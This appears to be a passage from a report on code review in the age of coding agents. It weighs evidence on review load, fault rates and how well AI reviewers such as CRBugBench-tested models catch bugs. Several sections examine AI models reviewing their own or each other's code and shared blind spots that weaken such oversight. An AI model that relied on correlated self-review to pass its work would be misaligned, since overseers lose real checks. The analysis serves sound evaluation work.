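CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer, reported about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written PRs as in human-written ones. This is weak evidence, because CodeRabbit benefits if customers believe that AI-written code needs more checking. An issue raised by a review tool may also be a matter of style or a false alarm, and larger PRs tend to have more issues whoever wrote them.

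To show that AI-written code is harder to review, researchers would have to find that reviewers catch a smaller share of its defects in the same reading time. Even an accurate count of defects would not show this. If reviewers catch half the defects in both kinds of code, they miss ten in a change with 20 defects and five in a change with ten. The first change does more damage, but reviewers are equally good at finding its defects.

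To test whether AI-written code is harder to review, researchers could plant similar defects in AI-written and human-written changes of the same size, without telling reviewers which was which. Comparing these reviewers with a second group who knew the authorship would show whether trust or distrust changes how carefully people read. None of the studies described here did this. Their evidence that AI has given reviewers more code to read is stronger than their evidence that each line has become harder to judge.

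### What reviewers say helps

Of all the developers in Newman and colleagues' survey, 82% had used AI in their own reviews, most commonly to understand a PR. Among those asked about its effects, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster. Only 4% said the quality had got worse, and 11% said they had become slower.

But people who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who had never used it, although the correlation was weak, at 0.16. AI may not have caused the difficulty, since people with too much to review have more reason to try it. One interviewee built a review agent after realising that he could spend eight hours a day on reviews alone. The comparison group was also small, because almost everyone had at least seen AI comments on the PRs they reviewed.

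Using AI for review creates some extra work. Of those who had seen AI comments on PRs, 89% had checked whether the comments were valid or relevant. More than half of respondents (54%) said AI missed important problems at least half the time, and about as many found its comments too wordy or complicated at least half the time. After relying on AI, 46% worried at least half the time that they hadn't looked closely enough themselves.

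The most popular remedy was for authors to check their own work first. In the questions about AI tools, respondents ranked having authors run an AI review before asking a person above every other option. Next came running several AI reviews on the same PR. A separate question covered other remedies and asked for the two most helpful:

| Remedy | Had used it or seen it used | Put it in their top two |
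|---|---|---|
| Expect authors to review their own PR first | 41% | 27% |
| Tell reviewers more about the author's intent | 36% | 26% |
| Write down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Have management encourage or reward reviewing | 27% | 16% |
| Require a PR to be ready before review | 41% | 15% |
| Block PRs that are too large or complex | 18% | 11% |
| Assign more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% |

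Authors could help with several of the problems above by checking the code themselves. An author who has read the code is more likely to notice an unnecessary function and be able to explain the rest. But an author who shares the agent's mistaken assumption about delivery charges will probably approve the code, so a reviewer who knows what the shop promised is still useful. An AI review won't help authors understand their code if they simply pass its comments to the agent that wrote the code.

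The ranking partly reflects which remedies people have encountered. Only 18% had used or seen a block on oversized pull requests, but 11% put it in their top two. If those who chose it had all used or seen one, that is a high proportion of the people with experience of it. Newman and colleagues did not test whether any remedy improved reviews, so the votes are more useful for choosing what to try than for judging what works.

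Labels showing reviewers how much of a change AI wrote were less popular, with 10% putting them in their top two. One interviewee said knowing this changed how they read a PR, because with AI-written code they also had to ask whether the change was needed. Others found such labels useless, or hard to apply to code that a person and an agent had written together. A label also doesn't show whether the author has read the code.

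## Do more faults reach users when review thins?

Reviewers who can't keep up skip some changes, approve others without comment or read faster. More faults won't necessarily reach users, because automated tests may catch the same mistakes, or the team may skip only harmless changes. To find out, researchers need to trace each fault in released software to the change that introduced it and check how reviewers handled that change.

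To measure whether review prevents faults, researchers need to compare changes of similar risk. Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes a month, of which 200 are risky. Without review, 10% of the risky changes and 1% of the safe ones would cause a fault, and review halves both rates. If people review only the risky changes, 5% of the reviewed changes cause a fault, compared with 1% of the unreviewed ones. Review then appears to increase faults, although it prevents ten a month.

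Researchers can adjust for the size, risk and author of each change, but not for differences they can't measure. A more reliable method is to choose at random which of a set of similar changes a person reviews. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the fault rate from 1% to 0.5%, a company would need nearly 5,000 changes in each group. The company that He and colleagues studied averaged about 7,000 pull requests a month, so such a trial is feasible for a large company.

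### Counting faults

Studies of review usually rely on one of four counts, each of which leaves out some faults and includes other things:

| Count | Leaves out | Also includes |
|---|---|---|
| Reverts | Faults that programmers correct without undoing the change | Working changes that a team withdraws for other reasons |
| Follow-up fixes | Faults that nobody has fixed yet | Corrections of much older mistakes |
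| Incidents, meaning service disruptions that a company logs | Faults that give wrong results while the service keeps running | Failures caused by hardware, heavy traffic or a supplier |
| Defect reports | Faults that users don't notice or don't report | Misunderstandings and requests for new features |

The faulty delivery charge would appear in only some of these measures. The shop would stay online, so it would log no incident. A programmer would correct one line instead of undoing the whole change. The shop would receive a defect report only if a customer spent exactly 50 euros, noticed the charge and complained. The correction would count as a follow-up fix whether the faulty line was a week old or five years old.

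All four counts also depend on people's habits. A company that starts logging minor disruptions will seem to have become less reliable. And a simple count gives a misspelled label the same weight as a fault that charges customers twice.

A detailed account of a single outage can avoid some of these problems, because investigators may be able to trace the failure to one change and find out who reviewed it. But the account can't show that a reviewer would have spotted the fault in a change nobody read, or that a person would have avoided the fault in a change an AI wrote. It also leaves out the unreviewed changes that worked.

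### What happened in Qt, VTK and ITK

McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, looked for a link between review and faults in released software. They studied two releases of Qt, which programmers use to build applications, and one each of VTK and ITK, which process images. All three open-source projects used the review tool Gerrit, so the researchers could match most changes in Qt and ITK, and about 39% of those in VTK, to their review records.

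They treated each directory of code as a component and counted the defects fixed in it during the six months after release. They found these fixes by searching change descriptions for a defect number together with a word such as "bug" or "fix". They used regression to relate the number of defects to review coverage, the share of a component's changes that were reviewed. The models could adjust for factors such as a component's size, complexity, earlier defects and number of occasional contributors.

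Components with higher review coverage tended to have fewer defects, but the link was statistically clear only in Qt 5.0.0 and VTK. The models predicted at least one defect in a typical Qt 5.0.0 component if people had reviewed less than 60% of its changes, and at least two if they had reviewed less than 6%. For VTK, the threshold for one defect was 29%. McIntosh and colleagues rounded every positive fraction up, so a prediction of 0.1 defects became one. The 60% threshold is therefore only the point where the prediction rose above zero.

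The paper's counts also allow a simpler comparison, without any adjustment for size or other differences:

| Release | Fully reviewed components with defects | Other components with defects |
|---|---|---|
| Qt 5.0.0 | 222 of 1,201 (18%) | 32 of 138 (23%) |
| Qt 5.1.0 | 131 of 1,175 (11%) | 56 of 162 (35%) |
| VTK 5.10.0 | 1 of 8 (13%) | 14 of 162 (9%) |
| ITK 4.3.0 | 20 of 125 (16%) | 4 of 93 (4%) |

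Without adjustment for other factors, fully reviewed components did clearly better only in Qt 5.1.0, one of the two releases where review coverage did not significantly improve the regression model. In Qt 5.0.0, coverage significantly improved the model, but the unadjusted difference could have been due to chance. The result therefore depends heavily on what the researchers adjusted for.

Some of the least-reviewed code was also unusual in other ways. Nine Qt components that handle serial ports, a type of hardware connection, had many defects, and people had reviewed at most 10% of the changes to each. Programmers had begun writing this code before Qt adopted Gerrit, in an experimental area with looser rules. The code might have had more defects than average even with full review.

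McIntosh and colleagues then tested whether the level of participation in reviews mattered. They used only fully reviewed components, and VTK had too few of these to analyse. They measured the share of changes that only the author had approved, the share approved faster than 200 lines an hour, and the share on which nobody but the author had commented. A high share of changes without discussion was associated with more defects in all three remaining releases. Self-approval was clearly linked to defects only in Qt 5.0.0, and fast approval only in Qt 5.1.0.

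For a typical component in either Qt release, the models predicted at least two defects if more than 71% of changes had no discussion. In Qt 5.0.0, they predicted five defects if 84% or more of changes were approved only by their own author. Both defect counts are rounded up.

Fast approval may have had a weaker link partly because the researchers had to estimate reading speed from the time between submission and approval. A change that waited two days and then got a ten-second glance did not count as hurried. The measure of discussion is more relevant to current practice because it roughly captures the silent approvals that became more common at He and colleagues' company.

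This still doesn't show that silent approvals cause defects. In some Qt components that supported older programs, more than 90% of changes had no discussion. McIntosh and colleagues suggest that the team had shifted its attention to newer features. Thin review may be only one of many reasons that neglected code can collect defects. The study also compared components rather than individual changes, so even in a component with many silent approvals, reviewers may have discussed the faulty change at length.

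The results may not apply to projects with weaker review habits. McIntosh and colleagues left out Android and LibreOffice because they could link only 2% and 14% of those projects' changes to reviews. The study also predates coding agents. Developers who approved their own changes in Qt had normally written them, but a developer who approves an agent's change may never have read it closely. Self-approval could be riskier now, although better automatic tests and AI reviewers could reduce the risk.

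### Faros's figures on AI use

Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) is more recent and much more alarming. Faros sells a platform that tracks and controls software teams' work, and the report uses two years of records from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. For each team, Faros compared the two quarters with the lowest AI use and the two with the highest:

| Measure | Change from low to high AI use |
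|---|---|
| Median time in review | +441.5% |
| Average time in review | +199.6% |
| PRs merged with no review by a person or AI | +31.3% |
| Average PR size | +51.3% |
| PRs merged per developer | +16.2% |
| Bugs per PR | +28.7% |
| Bugs per developer | +54% |
| Monthly incidents | +57.9% |
| Incidents per PR | +242.7% |

An increase of 441.5% means the median review took more than five times as long. Faros took its review times from teams' task-tracking systems, so these times measure how long a task stayed in the review stage, not how long anyone spent reading.

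The increase in unreviewed PRs is harder to interpret because Faros doesn't give the starting level. A rise from 4% to 5.25% of PRs would be a 31% increase, as would a rise from 40% to 52.5%. The report is also unclear about whether the 31% refers to the number of unreviewed PRs or their share of all PRs. If it refers to the number, and merged PRs rose by 16.2%, the unreviewed share rose by only about 13%.

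The most dramatic figure, a 242.7% rise in incidents per PR, doesn't fit the others. If monthly incidents rise by 57.9% and merged PRs rise by 16.2%, incidents per PR should rise by about 36%. A 242.7% rise would require the number of PRs to fall by more than half.

One possible explanation is that Faros calculated the figures from different groups of teams, since not every company records everything. A measure needed data from only six companies to be included. Another possible explanation is that averaging percentage changes can show an increase when the total number of incidents hasn't changed. If two teams merge equal numbers of PRs, and one goes from one incident per 1,000 PRs to four while the other goes from four to one, their total stays the same. But the first team's rate rises by 300% and the second's falls by 75%, so the average change is an increase of 112.5%. Faros doesn't explain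 how it combined the teams' results.

Its claim that each PR is now more than three times as likely to lead to an incident therefore needs independent confirmation. The bug figures are more consistent with one another. If each PR has 28.7% more bugs and each developer merges 16.2% more PRs, bugs per developer should rise by about 50%, close to the reported 54%.

Larger PRs may explain the rise in bugs per PR. PR size grew faster than bugs per PR, so bugs per changed line may have fallen by about 15%. Faros says it plans to study the effect of size. Users are still worse off if total bugs rise, but a fall in bugs per line would count against the idea that reviewers have become less effective.

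Even if every figure is accurate, the comparison can't isolate the effect of AI. AI use has grown over time, so the quarters with the most AI use will usually be the later ones. By then, a company may also have gained customers, reorganised its teams or begun recording incidents more thoroughly. Unlike He and colleagues in their study of output, Faros did not compare these teams with others whose AI use stayed the same. It also reported only measures that had a statistically significant correlation with AI use, so measures that stayed flat are missing.

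The effect of review is even harder to isolate, because the amount of code, the size of PRs and the share of code written by AI all changed at the same time. The average PR also received 25% more comments, so review did not get thinner in every respect, although some of those comments came from AI reviewers, which went from reviewing no PRs to reviewing a quarter of them. Faros doesn't report a comparison of reviewed and unreviewed PRs of similar size and risk, which it would need to show that skipping review causes incidents.

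Faros mainly blames the quality of the code that reaches reviewers. It recommends giving AI tools more information about a company's code and enforcing checks before review. That may be good advice, but Faros sells tools for controlling this kind of work. The report also has little evidence about agents that work independently, because they opened fewer than 1% of the PRs.

### What DORA found

DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, also found more trouble where teams used more AI, but it relied on a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals (Google Cloud, 2025). For *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), DORA asked them what percentage of changes disrupted service and needed a repair, and what percentage of deployments were unplanned fixes for bugs that users could see.

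Respondents chose from ranges, and 8% to 16% was the most common answer to both questions. A team whose failure rate had risen from 9% to 15% would give the same answer as before. Respondents may also not know their teams' percentages.

DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) restates the survey's finding that respondents who used more AI reported more instability, meaning more failed or reworked releases. Of all the outcomes DORA examined, only individual effectiveness had a stronger link with AI use. DORA measured these links on a standardised scale, so they can't be converted directly into a number of extra failures.

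The same respondents reported better code quality and more frequent delivery. Code can improve while failures increase if teams release so much more of it that they check each release less thoroughly. DORA suggests that the extra code overwhelms human review and the automated steps that prepare a release. This is plausible, but people who use more AI may also work at companies that were already less stable. The survey findings described here don't separate the effect of thinner review from that of more code.

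DORA expects the instability to be temporary while companies adapt. Its lead, Nathen Harvey, told TechTarget (2025) that it was no surprise to see speed improve before stability. DORA would have to follow the same companies over several years to confirm that the instability is temporary. Google also sells AI coding tools, so it benefits if customers regard early problems as a normal part of adoption. 61% of respondents never used AI agents that work in the background, so the survey mostly describes earlier ways of using AI.

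DORA and Faros disagree about whether good engineering practices protect a company. DORA argues that AI amplifies existing strengths and weaknesses. Faros says well-run organisations had the same problems as the rest, and that surveys capture how developers feel about their work rather than what happens later. But DORA did ask about failures in released software in its survey, and those results point in the same direction as Faros's.

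Some articles credit Faros's numbers to DORA, which makes the evidence look stronger because a reader who sees the figures under both names could think that two independent studies agree. Insoftex's *The State of Engineering Teams in 2026* (2026) presents increases of 441% in review time, 54% in bugs per developer and 242.7% in incidents per PR as findings of DORA's 2025 report, but they come from Faros's March 2026 analysis. Faros's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* may have caused the confusion by including Faros's own figures in a discussion of DORA's report.

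*The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (7ynk3r, 2026) wrongly attributes Faros's incident figures to DORA's 2026 report. It also cites a rise in the failure rate from 5% to 6%. That rise does come from DORA, but it is an assumption in a worked example, not a measurement. In the example, a company goes from 50 deployments a year to 56, so failures rise from 2.5 a year to about 3.4.

Faros's 2025 report found that bugs per developer rose by 9% with higher AI use, and its 2026 report, which covers a different set of teams, found a rise of 54%. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) credits Faros but misreports these two separate increases as a rise in the defect rate per developer "from 9% to 54%".

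### Why reverts can stay flat while faults rise

He and colleagues found that reverts did not become a larger share of PRs as AI use grew at the company they studied. This could be true even if more faults were reaching users there, as an invented example shows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| PRs merged in a month | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| PRs with a fault that reaches users | 20 | 60 |
| Faulty PRs that programmers revert | 10 | 20 |
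| Faulty PRs that programmers correct with a later fix | 10 | 40 |

Programmers revert 1% of PRs in both months, but the share with a fault rises from 2% to 3%, and users encounter three times as many faults. Programmers might choose a fix over a revert more often as PRs get larger, because reverting a large change also removes the parts that work. Agents may also make fixes quicker to write, which would fit the faster growth in bug fixes at He and colleagues' company.

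The studies may also disagree because companies skip review for different reasons. If one company skips it only for low-risk changes and another merges risky changes unread because nobody has time, the two could have the same share of unreviewed PRs but very different numbers of faults.

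## Can AI reviewers do the reading?

An AI reviewer can read every change a team submits, however many there are. GitHub's Copilot has run more than 60 million reviews, according to company figures that Osmani cites. To take over the reading from people, an AI reviewer has to find enough defects, including those missed by the model that wrote the code.

### How an AI review works

A review usually begins when somebody opens a pull request. A program gives the model the changed lines, the description of the change and instructions on what to look for. OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* describes a basic version in which a script prompts Codex to list its findings in a fixed format, then posts them as comments on the code.

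Many newer reviewers are agents that can also open other files, search the repository and run the code. In a post on training its own reviewer, OpenAI reports that these abilities raised the share of defects found and the share of comments that were correct. In the delivery example, such an agent could find the comparison on the invoice page, but it could find the shop's promise to its customers only if someone had written it down where the agent could read it.

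In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) recorded what ten models did while reviewing. Reading and searching made up 75% of the models' steps, and running code only 8%.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a tool that runs several agents in parallel to find bugs, checks their findings to remove false alarms and ranks the rest by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes on average. According to Anthropic's documentation, the findings neither approve nor block the pull request, so the team still decides. Teams can also add instructions about their own code. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 55% of those asked had done this.

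### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of a reviewer's comments that are right. Recall is the share of the defects present that the reviewer finds, which is the same as yield in the studies of human review. A reviewer can do well on one and badly on the other, as two invented reviewers of the same code show:

| | Cautious reviewer | Talkative reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Defects present | 100 | 100 |
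| Comments posted | 20 | 150 |
| Comments that correctly identify a defect | 18 | 60 |
| Precision | 90% | 40% |
| Recall | 18% | 60% |

Developers would accept nearly all of the cautious reviewer's comments, but 82 defects would remain. The talkative reviewer finds more than three times as many defects as the cautious one, but developers would be annoyed by it and might stop reading its comments. Filtering comments more strictly before posting them usually makes a reviewer more like the cautious one.

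A high acceptance rate is little evidence of high recall, because a missed defect produces no comment to accept or reject. The rate also measures precision imperfectly, since a developer may make a pointless change to close a comment, or ignore a correct one because the fix isn't worth the time.

*The Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), a post on Daniel Vaughan's blog, reports that 84% of the comments from four agents were useful, but that the agents together passed only 41.5% of the benchmark's tests. Vaughan blames a mismatch in what the agents looked at, not an inability to find real problems. Whatever the reason, someone who knew only the 84% figure would have expected a much higher pass rate.

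### How many real defects AI reviewers find

In 2024, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to point out mistakes in code that ChatGPT had written. McAleese and colleagues reported in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) that CriticGPT caught more bugs than people paid to review the code, but also reported some that did not exist. That study used answers to programming questions, and researchers have since tested agents on changes to real projects.

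Yang and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, built CRBugBench, the largest of the newer tests described here. They collected 1,000 bugs from 98 public projects and traced each to the pull request that introduced it. Reviewers had caught about half of these bugs before the code was merged, and the rest were found later. Each agent reviewed the original pull request without being told it contained a bug, and three language models judged whether any of the agent's first five findings matched the known bug.

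| Model | Bugs that people caught before merging | Bugs that people found only after merging | Average findings per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 2.1 to 2.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 2.7 to 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 2.7 to 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 5.8 to 6.8 |

Overall, recall rose from 47.7% with Opus 4.6 to 71.9% with Opus 5, released about five months later. Each Opus 5 review cost about $3 and took ten minutes. Opus 5 also found nearly two thirds of the bugs that had got past the original human reviewers, which is the best evidence so far that AI review can catch what people miss.

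Much of the improvement came from longer lists of findings. When only the first finding in each review is counted, recall rose from about 36% to 42%. Yang and colleagues did not measure precision. An Opus 5 review contained about six findings, and the judges checked only for the one known bug, so the others could be real defects, trivial remarks or false alarms. Counting false alarms requires code changes with nothing wrong in them. *SWR-Bench*, an earlier benchmark from 2025, includes such changes.

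The results also don't show that agents find more bugs than people. The researchers chose how many bugs of each kind to include, and the human reviewers' score of about 50% depends on that choice. They also couldn't include bugs that nobody has found.

Agents' performance fell by up to 25.5% on 800 further bugs from two large private repositories. Only 22.8% of those bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the public projects. Yang and colleagues estimate that this difference explains about a fifth of the drop in performance. Some of the public code may also have been in the models' training data, which could have made the bugs in the public projects easier to find.

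When the agents missed a bug, they had usually opened the file that contained it. Six of the strongest models opened the faulty file in 95.6% of reviews and commented on it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. In one change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model accepted a faulty condition because a code comment and the change's description both stated what the condition was supposed to do.

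*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) measured both recall and false alarms. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote short Python functions, and GPT-5.6 Terra reviewed 110 that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, and 150 that passed both. After eight readings of each, the reviewer had flagged 30.0% of the faulty functions and 16.0% of the correct ones as serious enough to block. The faulty functions were hard cases, because the visible tests had already removed the easy ones. Dong built the review system used in the study.

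A false-alarm rate of 16% can overwhelm developers if most changes are sound. Suppose a team submits 1,000 changes and 100 are faulty. At Dong's rates, the reviewer would flag 30 faulty changes and 144 sound ones, so only 17% of the flagged changes would be faulty.

The result also depends on what counts as a flag, so a company can make the same model look cautious or thorough by changing that setting. Dong had a stronger model than Claude Haiku, from the same vendor, review the same functions. It blocked less than 4% of the faulty functions and less than 4% of the correct ones. When Dong counted every finding, including advice, the model flagged 59.1% of the faulty functions and 34.0% of the correct ones.

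Other benchmarks give less encouraging results, though most of them tested older or smaller models. Daniel Vaughan's blog (2026) reports on AACR-Bench, which has 1,505 expert-checked comments on 200 pull requests. A review tool using Claude Opus 4.6 scored 25.1% on a combined measure of precision and recall. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), which tests whether models can follow defects through several rounds of review, found consistently low recall in existing review systems. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), the small model Llama 3.1 8B rejected about three quarters of the correct solutions to one set of problems, and an even larger share when researchers asked it to explain its judgement.

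### What companies report

Companies that use AI reviewers mostly publish figures about comments. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that OpenAI uses AI to review all its internal pull requests, and that more than 80% of developers' reactions were positive. ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* reports that developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the comments. OpenAI favoured precision over recall so that developers would keep trusting the tool. That may be sensible for a tool that helps human reviewers, but it makes these figures a poor argument for replacing those reviewers.

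Anthropic says its engineers marked fewer than 1% of its review tool's findings as incorrect. This counts only the errors that engineers marked, so the true error rate could be higher. InfoQ (2026) reports that the share of Anthropic's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company adopted the tool. Anthropic has not reported how many defects the tool misses.

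In Anthropic's figures, the tool reported fewer findings per line in large changes than in small ones. It averaged 7.5 findings on pull requests of more than 1,000 lines and 0.5 on those of fewer than 50, which works out to at most 7.5 findings per 1,000 lines in the large changes and at least 10 in the small ones. The large changes may have had fewer defects per line, but Yang and colleagues found that agents were less likely to catch a known bug in a larger change, so lower recall is probably part of the explanation.

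Results elsewhere vary widely. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), a company study by Cihan and colleagues, examined 4,335 pull requests. Developers resolved 73.8% of the automated comments, but pull requests took longer to close, as *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) notes. By contrast, *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) cites research in which developers left 60% to 70% of AI comments unresolved. In *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025), experts at the telecommunications company judged AI reviews of ten pieces of code and found some comments irrelevant or completely wrong.

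Few companies could calculate recall from their own records. In *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, Kerner (2026) reports a survey in which only 22% said their organisations track defects that reach users. LeadDev, a publisher for software engineers and their managers, surveyed 377 people in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished the questions. CodeRabbit, which sells AI review, sponsored the survey.

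### Do the writer and the reviewer miss the same defects?

In the same survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code that those agents wrote. Whether this is a problem depends on how often the reviewing agent misses the writing agent's mistakes.

Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of defects. If their misses are independent, they both miss 30% of 30%, or 9%. In general, if each misses a share *p* and the correlation between their misses is *r*, the share they both miss is *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 0.3, this gives:

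| Correlation between misses | Defects both reviewers miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 9% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 35% |
| 1 (misses coincide) | 30% | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second reviewer is half as useful as its 70% recall suggests, and at a correlation of 1 it adds nothing.

The same reasoning applies to a model that reviews its own code. If it missed a case because it misread the request, it may misread the request again during review. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewer with no separate statement of what the code should do can only compare the code with itself, and that two models from the same family will share blind spots. The argument is theoretical, so it can't establish how strongly the models' errors are correlated.

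In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested AI reviewers on 30 code samples, tutorials and presentation scripts produced by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 errors planted in them. Two separate reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%.

Song compared two reviews by the same model and found that both caught 52.2% of the errors that at least one caught. Across different models, the overlap was 37% to 46%. If the same-model figures come from the same pairs of reviews, the correlation between misses was about 0.5, as in the middle row of the table.

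Using a different model as the reviewer therefore seems to help. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. A cheaper model from another company was no better than Claude reviewing its own work. Song worked alone and could not verify some of the records. The errors were planted, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model overlooks its own mistakes.

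Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, did use the models' own mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each solved 116 programming-contest problems. Each then reviewed its own programs and the other's, without running them, and returned a final version. Hidden tests showed which programs worked:

| Writer | Reviewer | Faulty programs fixed | Working programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
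| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

GPT-5.5 fixed nearly two thirds of its own faulty programs, so a model can fix some of its own mistakes when it reviews its code. Claude fixed a few more of those programs than GPT-5.5 did, but it was also better at these problems to begin with. If the main advantage came from having a different model review the code, GPT-5.5 should have fixed more of Claude's ten failures than Claude did, but each fixed three. Ten failures are too few to rule out a modest benefit from using a different model.

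GPT-5.5 also broke 13 of Claude's working programs. The experiment made this easier by requiring the reviewer to return a complete program, whereas in ordinary review the author can reject a bad suggestion. An author who passes every comment straight to a coding agent loses that check.

On real projects, Yang and colleagues found no advantage in mixing models. One review by GPT-5.6 Sol found 57% of the known bugs. Three merged reviews by Sol found about 61%, and three merged reviews by different models found about 60%. If three Sol reviews had missed bugs independently of one another, together they would have missed only about 8% of the bugs instead of nearly 40%. The agent that merged the reviews could discard correct findings, which may explain some of the shortfall.

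Dong's repeated readings show a similar pattern. One reading caught 10.7% of the faulty functions. If the readings were independent, eight would have caught about 60%, but they caught only about half that. Twenty readings by models from three families caught 48.2% of the faulty functions but also flagged 36.0% of the correct ones.

Missing information may explain many of these shared misses. All three families missed 57 faulty functions, and for 44 of them, two models judged that the written request did not settle the right answer. Dong had this check done after seeing the results, and one of the two models was the agent that had run the study. If the judgement is right, a different reviewer would have had little chance of spotting those defects, but a clearer request might have helped.

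There is less reason to worry that models go easy on code because they recognise it as their own. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude chose its own solutions more often than a neutral model did, but this seemed to be mostly because it preferred code with written explanations, and the effect disappeared once the researchers removed differences in style. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often fail to correct errors in their own answers that they correct in someone else's. This is a reason to review code in a new session, although Song found no significant improvement from doing so.

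Research outside programming suggests that using different models may become less helpful over time. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. The same may not hold for code review, but a company that relies on two models should measure how many known defects both miss.

### What happens to the person reading the comments

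Many teams use AI comments to support a human reviewer. In LeadDev's November survey, 74% said a person always or usually checks what the AI flags. Checking those comments is less work than reading the change, but a person who does only that won't see the defects the AI missed.

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested how AI comments affect reviewers. They planted problems in short programs and had 29 professional developers carry out 72 reviews. A third of the reviews started without an existing review, a third started from a review by GPT-4, and a third started from a supposedly automatic review that listed every planted problem.

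| | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of planted problems reported | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Average number of problems reported, including others | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

GPT-4's reviews had already identified 42% of the planted problems on average. If the developers had found half of the rest, as they did when working alone, they would have reported about 71%. They reported 50%, the same as without help, so the comments seem to have replaced much of their own searching.

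Developers who had GPT-4's review mostly commented on places in the code that it had already mentioned, while those working alone commented on a wider range of places and differed more from one another. Several people who start from the same AI review may therefore be less independent than they appear.

Developers kept 89% of the issues that GPT-4 raised, but those beyond the problems planted in the code were mostly minor. Two outside developers gave the planted problems an average severity of 2.2 out of 3, compared with 1.6 for GPT-4's additional issues. In one program, GPT-4 missed a serious bug that converted numbers to base 8 instead of base 16. Even the complete review saved no time, because developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. The differences in time and confidence could have been due to chance.

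Comments may not always have this effect. In the experiment by Spadini and colleagues described earlier, one visible comment did not distract reviewers from other kinds of bug. GPT-4's reviews raised nearly nine issues on average, which may have made them look complete, but this explanation is untested.

Tufano and colleagues had only 24 reviews of each kind, and most of the planted problems concerned maintainability. GPT-4 is also much weaker than current models. Tufano and colleagues asked for replications, but none of the newer studies described here repeats the experiment with a 2026 model. A better model should leave fewer problems for a person to find, but it may also give people more reason to stop looking. Trębacz lists developers' over-reliance among the risks OpenAI has seen.

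Surveys differ on whether AI saves time. Most of the developers Newman and colleagues asked thought AI had made them faster. In a separate survey, reported in LeadDev's *Use of AI has us creating more code than we can review* (2026), 29% of respondents said reviews took longer with AI, 24% said they took less time and 47% saw no change.

These findings also affect how to read Yang and colleagues' most hopeful figure, that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1% of the bugs in CRBugBench. The calculation adds the bugs the agent found to those people had caught without it, so it assumes that people would read just as carefully once they had the agent's comments.

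### First pass, guide or approver

An AI reviewer can do three jobs, and its mistakes matter more in some than in others. As a first pass, it comments before the human review, and the author fixes what it finds. As a guide, it shows its comments to the human reviewer, who may use them to decide where to look. As an approver, it accepts changes that no person besides the author has reviewed.

An invented example shows how recall and human attention combine. Suppose a set of changes contains 100 defects and a person reviewing alone would find 50. The table shows how many defects would remain:

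| | AI finds 60 | AI finds 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone, without AI | 50 | 50 |
| AI first, then a person who finds half of the rest | 20 | 35 |
| AI first, then a person who finds a fifth of the rest | 32 | 56 |
| AI as approver | 40 | 70 |

A first pass by an AI reviewer helps most if the human reviewer stays careful. If the AI misses many defects and the person reviews less carefully because it has already checked the code, more defects remain than if the team had never used it. If the AI catches most defects, fewer remain than after a human review alone, even when the person simply approves the code after the AI's pass.

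The harm false alarms do also depends on how the AI reviewer is used. In a first pass, they waste the author's time. When the AI guides a human reviewer, they can draw that person away from the real defect. When the AI approves changes and sends doubtful ones to a person, a fair number of false alarms is tolerable, since each leads only to a human review that the team would otherwise have done. A missed defect is much worse when the AI is the approver, because nobody else reads the code before the team merges it.

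Tufano and colleagues recommend that people review the code themselves before they see the AI's comments. This should keep their judgment independent, but it saves no reading time. A team that is short of reviewers therefore has to choose between catching more defects with two separate readings and saving time by skipping the human one.

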